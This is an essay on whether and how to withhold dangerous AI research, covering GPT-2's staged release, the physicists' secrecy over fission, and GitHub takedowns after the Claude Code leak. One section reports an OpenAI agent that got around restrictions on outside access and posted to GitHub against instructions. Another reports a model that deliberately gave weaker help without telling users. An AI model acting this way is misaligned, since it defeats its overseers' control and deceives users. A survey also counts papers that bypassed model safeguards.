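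A public proof is probably less useful in AI than it was for Google. If an attack turns out to need fewer resources than expected, the owner of a vulnerable system can replace the encryption sooner. A government that learned that training needed only a tenth of the compute could lower its compute limits, but most other defenders would have no clear way to respond. Rivals would know exactly what to look for, and the largest could start testing ideas the same day.

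## How have AI researchers handled findings they thought too risky to publish?

AI developers have mostly decided for themselves what to hold back. The best-documented public example is the language model GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages over nine months in 2019. During that time, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, and a group at Brown University each tried to reproduce the model. Researchers have since proposed several norms for risky publications, but these have had little influence on anyone who did not already want to follow them.

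### GPT-2 in four steps

On 14 February 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. Its largest version had 1.5 billion weights and could write several coherent paragraphs on a given subject, though users usually needed a few attempts to get a good sample. OpenAI released a technical paper and the smallest of four versions. It withheld the other three, the training code and the dataset because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or produce abuse and spam in bulk.

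OpenAI withheld the weights, but the paper described the method and so disclosed much of the design. Five years later, OpenAI let people use o1 without explaining how to train it.

OpenAI called its decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that the delay would limit how many did so at first and that the field would use the time to discuss what it should publish. In May it settled on staged release, publishing in steps with time between them to watch for harm.

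| 2019 | What became public |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI's smallest model (124 million weights) |
| May | OpenAI's second model (355 million) and sample texts from all four |
| June | Leahy's training code and a model slightly larger than OpenAI's second |
| August | OpenAI's third model (774 million), then the Brown group's copy of the largest |
| November | OpenAI's largest model (1.5 billion) |

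OpenAI also gave four research organisations early access to study misuse, bias and detection. Under the legal agreement, a partner had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it and could not publish without written approval. OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds (summarised in Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*).

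The announcement divided the field. Crootof recalls that some critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and others suggested it rename itself "ClosedAI". The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* argued that refusing to publish cannot by itself contain a dangerous technology, because others will replicate any discovery within years or even months. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, disputed the common assumption that access to AI is good in itself. Even *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), which set out the case for release, left open whether OpenAI should have released the model.

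### Leahy changes his mind

Leahy was an undergraduate who had taught himself machine learning. Google lent him chips for free under a programme for researchers, and he trained his model for about a week on a cluster he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that he had spent 200 hours and €600 to €800 on the project. He promised to release the full model on 1 July unless someone showed him a convincing reason not to. He defended the plan in an 11,000-word essay, arguing partly that the technology could push people to deal better with misinformation, and asked readers to change his mind.

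Three OpenAI researchers talked to Leahy for an hour. He found them open and respectful, but he still meant to release the model. He then talked to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit group that works on the risks of advanced AI, and that conversation persuaded him not to. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his explanation. He had come to think that somebody would eventually create something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed accepted safety norms before then. He thought everyone would hurry if researchers ridiculed or penalised people for delaying a release. He cancelled the release six days after publishing his essay, though he still stood by most of his earlier arguments.

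Leahy's model also performed poorly. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so a lower score is better. On one test his model scored 44 and OpenAI's scored 19, and on another they scored 109 and 9. In *Addendum*, he admitted that he had mixed training data into his tests and had used measures he did not understand. He doubted his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, although he thought its faults were easy to fix and others might use the model as a shortcut to a better one.

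The episode is therefore weak evidence that persuasion can keep a dangerous model private. Some LessWrong commenters called the decision symbolic, and one suspected that Leahy had changed his mind because high-status people had taken him seriously. The post's author replied that an hour with OpenAI had not changed Leahy's mind, which would be odd if he had mainly wanted status. I find this fairly convincing, but Leahy still gave up little by keeping the model private.

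A commenter thought that Leahy should have written to OpenAI privately before issuing a public ultimatum. Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have talked to Leahy if the plan had not been public, which is less encouraging for a cautious author without connections.

### The Brown group publishes

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen were master's students with no experience in language modelling. They adapted the code of Grover, the fake-news model, and collected their own training data from the web. *OpenGPT-2* puts the cost of training at about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google again provided. Their model performed about as well as OpenAI's on most of their tests. They released it in August, about three months before OpenAI released the original.

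The two beginners who replicated GPT-2 gave two reasons for releasing their model. They argued that if they could replicate GPT-2, many other people could too, so withholding the model offered little protection. They also believed that large language models were the best available tool for countering the text they generate, so defenders needed access to them.

The first reason is weaker than it seems, because a spammer without $50,000 or a generous sponsor could not have repeated the project but could download the weights once they were public. OpenAI expected its staged release to slow people with little or moderate skill, and did not claim that it would stop a government. The argument about defence was stronger, and OpenAI gave the same reason when it released its largest model in November. With the model, it released a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the model's texts. OpenAI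 warned that the detector was not accurate enough to rely on alone, and that adversaries could use it to learn how to evade detection.

The two sides hardly communicated. The Brown group tried several times to ask OpenAI about details of the model, without success. Solaiman and colleagues write that OpenAI was largely unable to find out how far other replication efforts had got, and they recommend better communication channels between organisations.

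### What OpenAI found out about misuse

OpenAI watched online forums where people had organised disinformation or hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, but no working tools and no clear cases of misuse. The people discussing misuse showed little technical understanding, and they discussed it less by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues think press coverage of the announcement had prompted the talk. If so, OpenAI's warning had created a small attention hazard of the kind Bostrom describes.

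OpenAI's partners tested the danger more directly. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including jihadism and white supremacy, which showed that extremists could do the same. A Cornell team asked people how credible they found the model's texts. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, the next largest 6.72 and the one below that 6.07. Because the largest version's texts were only slightly more credible than those of the next largest, OpenAI became more willing to release it.

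In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The Brown group's copy had been public for about three months by then, so OpenAI's restraint alone does not explain the lack of misuse. Most likely, GPT-2's text was too unreliable to be worth the trouble for most abusers. However, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see what skilled criminals or governments were doing, and it knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

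The delay did produce useful studies before the full release, and it hindered researchers little because they could work with the smaller versions. But it was an easy case, since the worst plausible outcome was more spam and propaganda. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) discusses a retrospective essay by Jack Clark, one of the OpenAI researchers who had talked to Leahy. Clark compares such forecasts to trading in financial markets, where people can be right about what will happen and still badly wrong about when.

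### Norms since 2018

Several developers followed OpenAI's example in 2019. The Grover team held back its largest model at first, and the start-up AI21 Labs released a text generator only in a size that matched the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover. This norm was fragile because a single release of a larger model would have raised the limit for every developer.

MIRI had gone further in 2018, when it decided to keep its research private by default. Its researchers would publish a result only if they specifically decided to, whereas most AI researchers publish unless they have a reason not to. (MIRI has since also proposed legal restrictions on AI research.) A private default prevents hasty publication and avoids giving rivals the kind of hint that OpenAI and Google did when they announced results but withheld the details. But outsiders can't judge whether the unpublished work was dangerous,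 valuable or wrong.

OpenAI began work on publication norms in 2019 with the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and research groups. In 2021 the Partnership published six voluntary recommendations. It asked researchers to report more about the possible consequences of their work and to make it normal to discuss them. It asked research leaders to review those consequences early and to commend staff who identify problems. It asked conferences and journals to consider consequences in peer review, with a separate process for risky papers.

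In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work. The following year it replaced the statement with a checklist. Authors could satisfy either rule by writing something down. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, see the same weakness in their own field, and cite an audit of the NeurIPS statements to support the point that a norm alone does not make researchers deal with harm.

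### What authors of attack software do

Happe and Cito's study is the best evidence on current practice in a plainly dangerous field. They examined 54 papers that present AI agents for breaking into computer systems. These agents choose and carry out the steps of an attack, and anyone who obtains one can use it against a new target.

Thirty-one of the papers acknowledged that others could misuse the work. Only eight took a concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access to the code, reporting a newly found flaw to the maker, or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Seven of these were among the 31. By contrast, 49 papers described precautions that protected the experiment itself, such as running the agent in an isolated network.

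Researchers released their code for 21 papers, and for six more they published the attack prompts without the full code. In four papers, they said they were withholding code or restricting access for security reasons, and 23 papers did not mention availability. In nine papers, the researchers had bypassed a commercial model's safeguards, and none mentioned reporting this to the company, although coordinated disclosure suits such flaws.

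These figures describe only what the papers report, so some authors may have been more careful than they appear. Thirty-eight papers included some precaution, if that covers code left unreleased for any reason and general advice such as hardening systems. There is little sign that journals and conferences made authors more careful. The peer-reviewed papers discussed ethics less often than the preprints, although the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

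Six security conferences can reject papers that break their 2026 ethics rules. USENIX Security, for example, requires authors to weigh harms against benefits and to list either their precautions or the remaining risks. Happe and Cito expect researchers to keep describing dangers without reducing them, because doing so satisfies most of the rules.

### A ladder for withholding

The most detailed recent proposal is a four-level disclosure ladder by Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*:

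- **L0, public:** the authors release code, results and, where the law permits, data.
- **L1, public with redactions:** they remove sensitive prompts, weights or attack details and record why.
- **L2, controlled access:** they share the sensitive parts with vetted outsiders who can check or attack the work.
- **L3, delayed release:** they announce now that a result exists and why they are withholding it, and release the rest when the risk has fallen or defences exist.

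A committee decides on each restriction. It includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer who did not work on the study, and at least one outside expert. Its members must state who could misuse the material, how they could do it, how much harm is likely, whether a milder restriction would do, which level they chose, and when they will reconsider. Omitting any of these is a reason to refuse the restriction. The committee logs the decision publicly under its members' names. Anyone can challenge it, and at least half of the members hearing the challenge must be new.

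Navaie designed the ladder for research on AI safety, where the aim is to let others check a claim that a system is safe. It would work less well for capability designs, since redaction (L1) cannot hide a dangerous main idea and an announcement (L3) would encourage rivals. The ladder has no level for telling no one. An independent researcher could still use the five questions, but would have to find people willing to serve on the committee, and no one could make the researcher wait for the committee's answer.

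### Is safety a pretext?

Whittlestone and Ovadya report the complaint that withholding GPT-2 was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. Both criticisms have some support, since the Brown group published a substitute within six months and withholding the model brought OpenAI a great deal of attention.

But OpenAI's conduct after the announcement fits sincere caution better. The company gave its reasons and its doubts, let outside researchers study the model, published findings that made the danger look smaller, and then released everything it had promised to. If it had wanted only to protect a lucrative secret, it would not have published the paper in February. OpenAI may well have been worried and also enjoyed the publicity.

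Other cases look more commercial. Google stated in 2019 that it reviewed research for potential abuse before sharing it, weighing the risks against the benefits. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, was delaying some papers to protect its competitive position. Such a delay may still keep a dangerous method from other people for a while, but it isn't evidence that the laboratory judged the method dangerous. Safety and commercial motives were harder to separate when Anthropic limited the release of its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, because restricting a powerful model can prevent misuse and also keeps its abilities in the hands of the company and its chosen users.

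Crootof suggests that developers can be open about what a system does and why they are withholding it, so that outsiders can criticise weak excuses. Navaie's rules would go further by requiring a date or condition for reconsidering the decision. A developer with a real safety concern should find this fairly easy to accept, but one protecting a product will have trouble naming the danger or saying when it will have passed.

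### Who had to comply

None of these practices bound a person who belonged to no institution. MIRI's policy applied to its own staff, and the NeurIPS and security-conference rules apply to people who submit papers to those conferences. OpenAI's agreement gave it a veto, but only over partners who had signed in exchange for early access. Leahy and the Brown students belonged to universities but made their own decisions. They made opposite choices, and neither choice carried a formal penalty.

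Google supplied the chips for both replications, so it was probably the only organisation that could have imposed a condition on both. Leahy recalled that Google had not asked him for a rigorous application, and the Brown group noted that Google's help did not imply endorsement of their views. A loan agreement could have required borrowers to consult OpenAI or wait a few months before releasing a copy. But such a condition works only while the compute is too expensive for the author to buy. By May 2024, anyone could train the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for about $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*).

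## Why is it hard to govern publishers who belong to no institution?

Leahy kept his copy of GPT-2 private in 2019, but the Brown group released theirs, so his restraint made little difference. When several people hold the same design, the least cautious of them decides whether it is released. A laboratory can sometimes overrule its staff, but nobody has that authority over strangers, who may not even know of one another.

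### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) argues that when any member of a group can take a step alone, someone takes it more often than the group's shared judgement would support, even if everyone means well. Each person estimates how much more good than harm publishing would do. Some estimates are too high and others too low, and the person with the highest estimate publishes. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

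Suppose that each of n people would publish with probability p, independently of the others. All of them hold back with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that someone publishes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 per cent, this is about 10 per cent for 10 people, 63 per cent for 100 and more than 99.99 per cent for 1,000.

Bostrom and colleagues derive p, the chance that a given person publishes, from people's errors. In one of their examples, publishing would do one unit of net harm, and each person's estimate of that harm is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. A person wrongly concludes that publishing would be beneficial about 16 per cent of the time. With only four such people, the chance that at least one of them publishes is about half.

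If publishing is beneficial, it helps that many people can do it, because a few overcautious ones can't stop the rest. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a reason for restraint only when publication would do more harm than good.

Let n be the number of people who know a design, whether they found it independently or were told about it. For a new design, n is often small. An author who sends a draft to ten people to ask whether it is safe to publish adds ten people who could leak it.

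### When decisions are not independent

People who work on AI read the same papers and run similar tests, so their mistakes are likely to coincide. Suppose that in one case out of ten, a misleading small test makes a design look harmless, and each person then has a 10 per cent chance of publishing it. In the other nine cases, nobody publishes. Each person's average chance of publishing is 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one of 100 people publishes is about 10 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if their mistakes were independent. Adding more people hardly raises it. Asking a colleague is also less useful when mistakes coincide, since the colleague may trust the same misleading test.

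Differences in people's willingness to publish increase the danger. If 99 people would never publish and one certainly would, the average chance of publishing is again 1 per cent, but publication is certain, and making the other 99 more careful does not change that. *Should all AI research be published?* (Harris, 2021) reports a similar worry from Rosie Campbell, who worked on publication norms at the Partnership on AI. She warned that a single team that rejects a norm can undermine everyone else's efforts.

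People also react to one another. If a rumour that a rival is about to publish raises each person's probability of publishing from 1 to 5 per cent, the chance that at least one of 100 people publishes rises from 63 to 99 per cent. This is a good reason to follow Shevlane and Dafoe's advice not to count "somebody else will publish it soon" as an argument for publishing.

### Remedies that strangers rarely use

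One remedy is for everyone who could publish to share their evidence and reach a joint judgement. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that these people may be unable to identify one another, that they may still disagree after a full discussion, and that sharing the evidence may spread the dangerous information.

Another remedy requires no communication. Before publishing, a person can ask what the design's value would be if everyone else who held it had decided against publishing. Their decision not to publish would be evidence that the person's estimate is too high. In the paper's example, the value of publishing is zero on average and varies about as much as people's errors in estimating it. The best rule for two people is to publish only if the estimate exceeds 0.54, and for four people the threshold is 1. Few people could do this calculation for a real decision. A lone author also can't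 tell whether others are silent because they saw a danger or because they never found the design.

People can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do, by following an existing law or custom or by holding a majority vote. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would work if everyone obeyed it, because the most optimistic person would no longer decide automatically. But strangers have no list of voters and no way to make those who are outvoted accept the result. National laws can settle whether to publish within a country, but then the country that most favours publication decides for the world.

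An author working alone could at least imagine a vote among everyone capable of publishing the design, and publish only if a majority would approve. This requires no money or institution. But people often overestimate how many others agree with them, and someone determined to publish has no reason to try it.

Bostrom and colleagues also acknowledge the objection that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, would probably have lost a vote among the officials who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, treats this concession as a serious weakness. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to dissent that some extra unilateral action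 was useful. The objection is persuasive against a general duty to conform. It has less force against a short delay while the author seeks advice, because publication is irreversible and the author can still publish later.

### The missing points of control

A laboratory meets several people and rules that can delay or change a publication. An independent researcher meets few of them.

| Point of control | What it can do at a laboratory | What changes for an independent researcher |
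|---|---|---|
| Employer | Read a paper before release, delay it, discipline staff | Nobody has to see the post first |
| Funder | Attach conditions to money and withdraw it | The author pays, or borrows chips with few conditions |
| Ethics board | Ask about possible harm and refuse approval | The author has no board to apply to |
| Journal or conference | Consult experts, demand changes, reject the paper | A blog or code site has no referees |
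| Export office | Require a licence for controlled technology | The rules may still apply, but no compliance staff will raise them |
| Laws with a size threshold | Make the largest developers assess and report risks | The author's own work is usually too small to count |

These controls are imperfect even for laboratories. Ethics boards mostly consider people who take part in experiments, so they may have little to ask about a training method. Still, each control gives somebody a chance to notice a problem before publication. It can also give researchers advice, so they don't have to make the whole decision themselves.

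Independent publishers also have less commercial reason for secrecy than AI companies do. Willison (2026) quotes a November video for investors in which Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls methods that save compute a competitive advantage. An author with eight chips gains no such advantage from secrecy, and publishing may be the best route to a reputation or a job.

Pseudonyms make it harder to approach the author. The blogger who extended LLaMA's context window was known as kaiokendev. A worried reader could have messaged the account, but couldn't have called a department head or asked a mutual friend for help. A pseudonym can also protect an author from the coercion that Gidney fears, so using one isn't a sign of bad intent. A government may have no legal power over an author who lives abroad, and the author's own government may welcome publication.

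### The physicists of 1939 and 1940

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, tried to stop a dangerous publication without any authority. In early 1939 he had no job or permanent home. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs his campaign from letters and interviews.

In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more neutrons, they might split other nuclei in a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. Szilard wanted to keep such results from Nazi Germany. When he raised the idea with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, which he thought unlikely, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would work.

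On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was working on the same question. Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that he told Joliot-Curie nobody should publish if the neutrons appeared. Weart describes a more tentative letter, in which Szilard wrote that some physicists in New York were considering secrecy and that a cable would follow if they agreed. Fermi wrote to Paris two days later without mentioning secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

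The Columbia group had found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy but accepted the majority's wish and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the group's papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery, but the journals would wait to print them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington agreed to help.

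Joliot-Curie refused to join the pact. Smyth's official American history of the bomb, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributes his refusal to a letter that had already appeared in the *Physical Review*. Weart gives a fuller explanation. Joliot-Curie believed in open science and doubted that everyone would honour the pact, which seemed to come from two refugees with little standing. His group also wanted credit, partly because it would help them raise money for nuclear power. They thought a bomb was many years away and that the Germans would see the private papers anyway. A news report had also wrongly suggested that the Americans had already published the same discovery.

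The other physicists then published too. In April the French estimated that each fission released three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments. Joliot-Curie's refusal had been enough to end the plan to withhold results, although he had a laboratory, colleagues and a public reputation. His belonging to an institution did not help, because no institution had authority over all the groups.

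After war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but most Americans did not. Szilard withheld a paper of his own and persuaded other authors, one at a time, to do the same. Louis Turner agreed to delay a paper on what physicists later named plutonium. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to conceal how few neutrons carbon absorbs. George Pegram, who oversaw the Columbia group, eventually asked Fermi to keep the figure secret. German scientists later measured it wrongly and gave up on carbon, which would have been a practical material for a reactor.

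In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a paper on the first step towards making plutonium. They hadn't connected their work with fission, so they weren't defying anyone. The paper provoked protests and helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, to establish a voluntary review system. Journal editors sent papers they were unsure about to a committee of the National Research Council, whose members circulated them and advised whether to print them. Within weeks the system controlled almost all American publication on fission.

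The war was probably the main reason this attempt succeeded. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The request now came from a respected national body, and Breit promised to publish the papers eventually with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The task was also easier because nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office, and the committee no longer needed Joliot-Curie's consent. Smyth adds that war work soon absorbed most physicists, so few papers remained to review.

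AI researchers today can publish without an editor, so copying Breit's committee would not be enough. Breit's promise about credit is easier to copy, and a coordinator like CERT/CC could make it. The French response also suggests that a request should come from someone the researcher respects, and should state clearly what it asks the researcher to do.

### Why people publish

Wanting credit is often an innocent reason to publish. Szilard saw that young physicists would lose more than famous ones by staying silent, and suggested that the government compensate them with extra salary. An independent researcher may lose even more, because a successful post may be the only evidence of skill an employer ever sees.

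Some people publish on principle. Fermi regarded publication as part of scientific morality. Harris recounts that a team set out to replicate GPT-2 because it thought restricted access would keep safety researchers from studying the latest systems. Such people may still agree to a delay, as Fermi did, if somebody shows them a specific danger, but a general appeal to caution is unlikely to persuade them.

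Other publishers distrust the people who would keep such information secret. In the late 1970s, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published what they found. Bostrom and colleagues report that the staff thought secrecy let a small security elite decide nuclear policy without public scrutiny.

Large AI companies provoke similar distrust. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Fable 5 model would deliberately give weaker help with building frontier language models, without telling the user. Willison reports that Anthropic reversed the policy after an outcry from researchers. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, responded that Anthropic was doing the opposite of what was safe by using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering others. He argued that a laboratory that wants to slow self-improving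 AI should itself stop using the top-ranked model for this work and let everyone else use it. Howard himself wanted research on self-improvement to be open and as widespread as possible, not slowed down.

Howard's proposal would reduce the leading company's advantage, which is a serious benefit if the main danger is concentrated power. But it might not stop the frontier from advancing, as he claimed it would, because a laboratory in second place could use the best model to build a better one. If the main danger is that nobody can control the resulting systems, giving more groups the means to build them could increase that danger.

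Many developers also believe the technology is inevitable. Jeff Clune, an AI researcher who co-founded a company to work on self-improving AI, gives this as a reason for doing the work carefully (*Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*). He also expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. But even if someone is sure to discover a design eventually, defenders may need the time before that happens.

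A worried reader could address some of these motives by offering credit or a convincing explanation. Distrust is harder to overcome, especially if the request to stay silent comes from a company that would profit from it.

### The cost of false alarms

Szilard had already urged physicists in Britain in 1935 to keep work on chain reactions secret, but they thought his proposed reaction unworkable. Weart notes that the mechanisms Szilard had in mind then would not have worked, though he was right about the danger.

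Most posts that announce an AI breakthrough probably deserve the same scepticism. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the user chrisjmccormick proposed changes to the training of a small language model after seeing a better score. Karpathy tested the changes and found no benefit. Chrisjmccormick confirmed that one of them had stopped helping after the project adopted a different number format, and withdrew the proposal.

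When real breakthroughs are rare, even a fairly good test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 worrying posts describe a real breakthrough. A quick check catches 9 of them but also flags 99 of the other 990, so only one in 12 of its alarms is justified. Each public alarm may draw attention to a post that few people had read, and repeated mistakes would teach authors to ignore warnings. It therefore makes sense to ask the author privately and test the claim before warning the public, although a quick test may miss a gain that appears only at scale.

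### An agent that published by itself

In 2026 an AI agent published a training method against its instructions. OpenAI had given an unreleased model the NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest in which Jordan worked on Muon. The model found a faster way to lower the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model*, researchers told it to report its scores only on Slack, the company's internal message service. It got around the restrictions on outside access and followed the contest's instructions to post to GitHub.

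Someone closed the post, but other contributors had already cited it in their own posts, one of which came from another company's AI model (Punto Informatico's *Un modello AI di OpenAI ha pubblicato dati su GitHub*). The speed-up was for a small model, so there is little reason to think the post was dangerous. But the result became public even though OpenAI had an employer's control over the work and had given a clear instruction.

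Agents could greatly increase the number of potential publishers in the formula above, but copies of one model are not independent. A fault that makes one copy publish may affect thousands, and a single repair may fix them all. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company paused access to the model, added monitoring of its whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. A person running an open-weight agent at home, by contrast, might never notice that it had posted anything.

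## What does a takedown achieve once copies exist?

A takedown, in which a host removes material because of a complaint or under its own rules, can get rid of most of the copies that are easy to find, but it can't make readers forget a method. People who expect a takedown may also rewrite the material in a form that is harder to remove, as happened in 2026 with the code of a popular AI product.

### The Claude Code leak

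Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, combines a hosted AI model with agent software called a harness. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic released an update that mistakenly included an internal debugging file. Anyone who downloaded the update could use the file to get the harness's original source code, about 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. The model's weights did not leak, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*.

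The security researcher Chaofan Shou soon found the file. Within hours people had copied the code across GitHub, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). A post on X that claimed to link to the code drew more than 30 million views. In The Star's *Anthropic rushes to limit leak of Claude Code source code* (2026), the security specialist Melissa Bischoping said that adversaries could have learned the same things by reverse engineering, but that the leak made this much easier. The code also revealed some of Anthropic's defences, including one that fed false information to competitors who tried to train their own models on Claude Code's traffic.

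Anthropic withdrew the update and complained to GitHub under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the American law on online copyright. Anthropic named a project repository containing the leaked code and claimed that most of its forks, the linked copies that users had made, infringed to the same extent. GitHub therefore disabled the whole network of more than 8,100 repositories, according to the technology site PiunikaWeb (2026).

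Many of these repositories had never held the leaked code. Some developers lost forks of a public repository that Anthropic maintains for Claude Code. Boris Cherny, who created the product, said these removals were unintentional. Within hours Anthropic narrowed its request to one repository and 96 forks, which let GitHub restore the others (Jenkins, 2026, *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*).

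The figure of 8,100 is therefore a poor count of the leaked copies. If only the last 97 repositories contained the code, almost 99 per cent of those that GitHub disabled did not. The code was probably in more than 97, since Landymore wrote in *Anthropic Suddenly Cares Intensely About Intellectual Property*, after the retreat, that people could still find copies on GitHub.

GitHub had changed its rules in 2014 to avoid this kind of mistake. Until then, disabling one repository automatically disabled everything linked to it. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* announced that copyright owners would have to investigate and name each fork. But GitHub makes an exception for networks of more than 100 repositories if the owner claims that all or most of the forks infringe. It used this exception for an earlier Anthropic notice, taking down a network of 438 repositories (GitHub, 2025). The 2026 notice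 affected about a sixth as many repositories as all the DMCA notices GitHub handled in 2025 combined.

Meanwhile, the Korean developer Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's Codex, a rival programming assistant, to rewrite the core of the harness in another programming language, and posted the result overnight as Claw-Code. According to Slashdot (2026), the aim was to keep the information available without risking a takedown. Jin also said that credit from xAI, another of Anthropic's competitors, had greatly helped with the rewrite.

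Claw-Code's own page, instructkr's *Rewriting Project Claw Code*, claimed that the project had gained 50,000 stars (users' bookmarks) in two hours, faster than any earlier project on GitHub. Jenkins puts the later total at 100,000. The project was still online at the end of April, a month after the leak.

### Why copyright doesn't cover a design

Copyright protects how a program is written, but not the method it carries out. American copyright law expressly excludes ideas, procedures and methods of operation. Anyone may therefore explain in their own words how Claude Code decides what information to show its model, and a programmer may write a new program from that explanation.

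Claw-Code is a harder case because Jin started from the leaked code. Publishing a translation of a novel requires the copyright owner's permission, and the same may be true of translating a program into another programming language. Companies that want to imitate a competitor's software without infringing its copyright often use two teams. One studies the original and describes what it does, and the other writes new code from the description without seeing the original. An AI agent that reads the old code and then writes the new code does both jobs. Jenkins thinks Claw-Code is probably a derivative work, meaning one based closely on an earlier work, but points out that no court has tested this.

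Anthropic's own claim may have a weakness, because Claude reportedly wrote about 90 per cent of Claude Code and an American appeals court has ruled out copyright for work created entirely by an AI system. Anthropic would probably have to show that its staff had shaped the code enough to count as authors. If an agent invents a training method and writes all the code for it, the code may have no copyright owner.

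A lone researcher who publishes willingly normally owns the copyright in the paper or code and has no wish to complain. A worried company can't use copyright to remove work it doesn't own, and GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* warns that people who knowingly make false claims may have to pay damages.

Copyright may again help an author who later regrets publishing. The author can send takedown notices against exact copies, but not against somebody else's explanation of the method. Even this may fail if the author released the code under an open-source licence, because such licences let others copy and share it, and authors usually can't withdraw that permission.

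### The arithmetic of copying

Suppose that 8,100 repositories really do contain a dangerous design and hosts remove 99 per cent of them. That leaves 81. What happens next depends on whether people make copies faster than hosts remove them. If each copy leads to new ones at a rate of b per day and hosts remove copies at a rate of r per day, the number after t days is roughly

N(t) = N(0) × e^((b − r)t)

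With b = 0.5 and r = 0.2, the 81 copies grow back to 8,100 in about 15 days. If hosts remove copies three times as fast, so that r = 0.6, the number falls, but it still takes about 44 days to drop from 81 to one.

A single round of takedowns reduces the number of copies, but it doesn't change how fast people make new ones or how fast hosts remove them. To eliminate the copies, hosts have to keep removing them faster than people make them, at least until people lose interest. Interest usually fades anyway, which can make the takedowns look more effective than they were.

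The formula also leaves out copies that hosts can't see. Someone who saved the file to a laptop can post it again a year later, and closing the account that posted it may not help. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* describes criminals who spread malware through fake AI projects on GitHub. When GitHub removed one of their repositories, they opened another account under a different name.

Rewrites are missing from the formula too. Removing every copy of Anthropic's original code would have left Claw-Code online.

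### LLaMA and the size of weights

Trained weights should be easier to contain than a paper, partly because the files are much larger. The table uses a connection speed of 100 megabits per second, which is typical of good home internet.

| Material | Approximate size | Time to download |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-page paper | 1 megabyte | less than 0.1 seconds |
| Claude Code's debugging file | 60 megabytes | 5 seconds |
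| The four LLaMA models of 2023 | 220 gigabytes | 5 hours |
| A leading open model | 1 terabyte | 22 hours |

Someone can email a paper, paste it into a chat or print it. A site that gave a one-terabyte model to 1,000 people would have to send a petabyte of data, which few hobbyists could afford. A host can also recognise an exact copy of the weights by its hash, though changing a single number in the file changes the hash.

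The more important difference is that a person who has understood a ten-page paper can write another one, but nobody can memorise or paraphrase the weights of a large model. If hosts and users deleted every copy of the weights, anyone who wanted the model would have to train it again.

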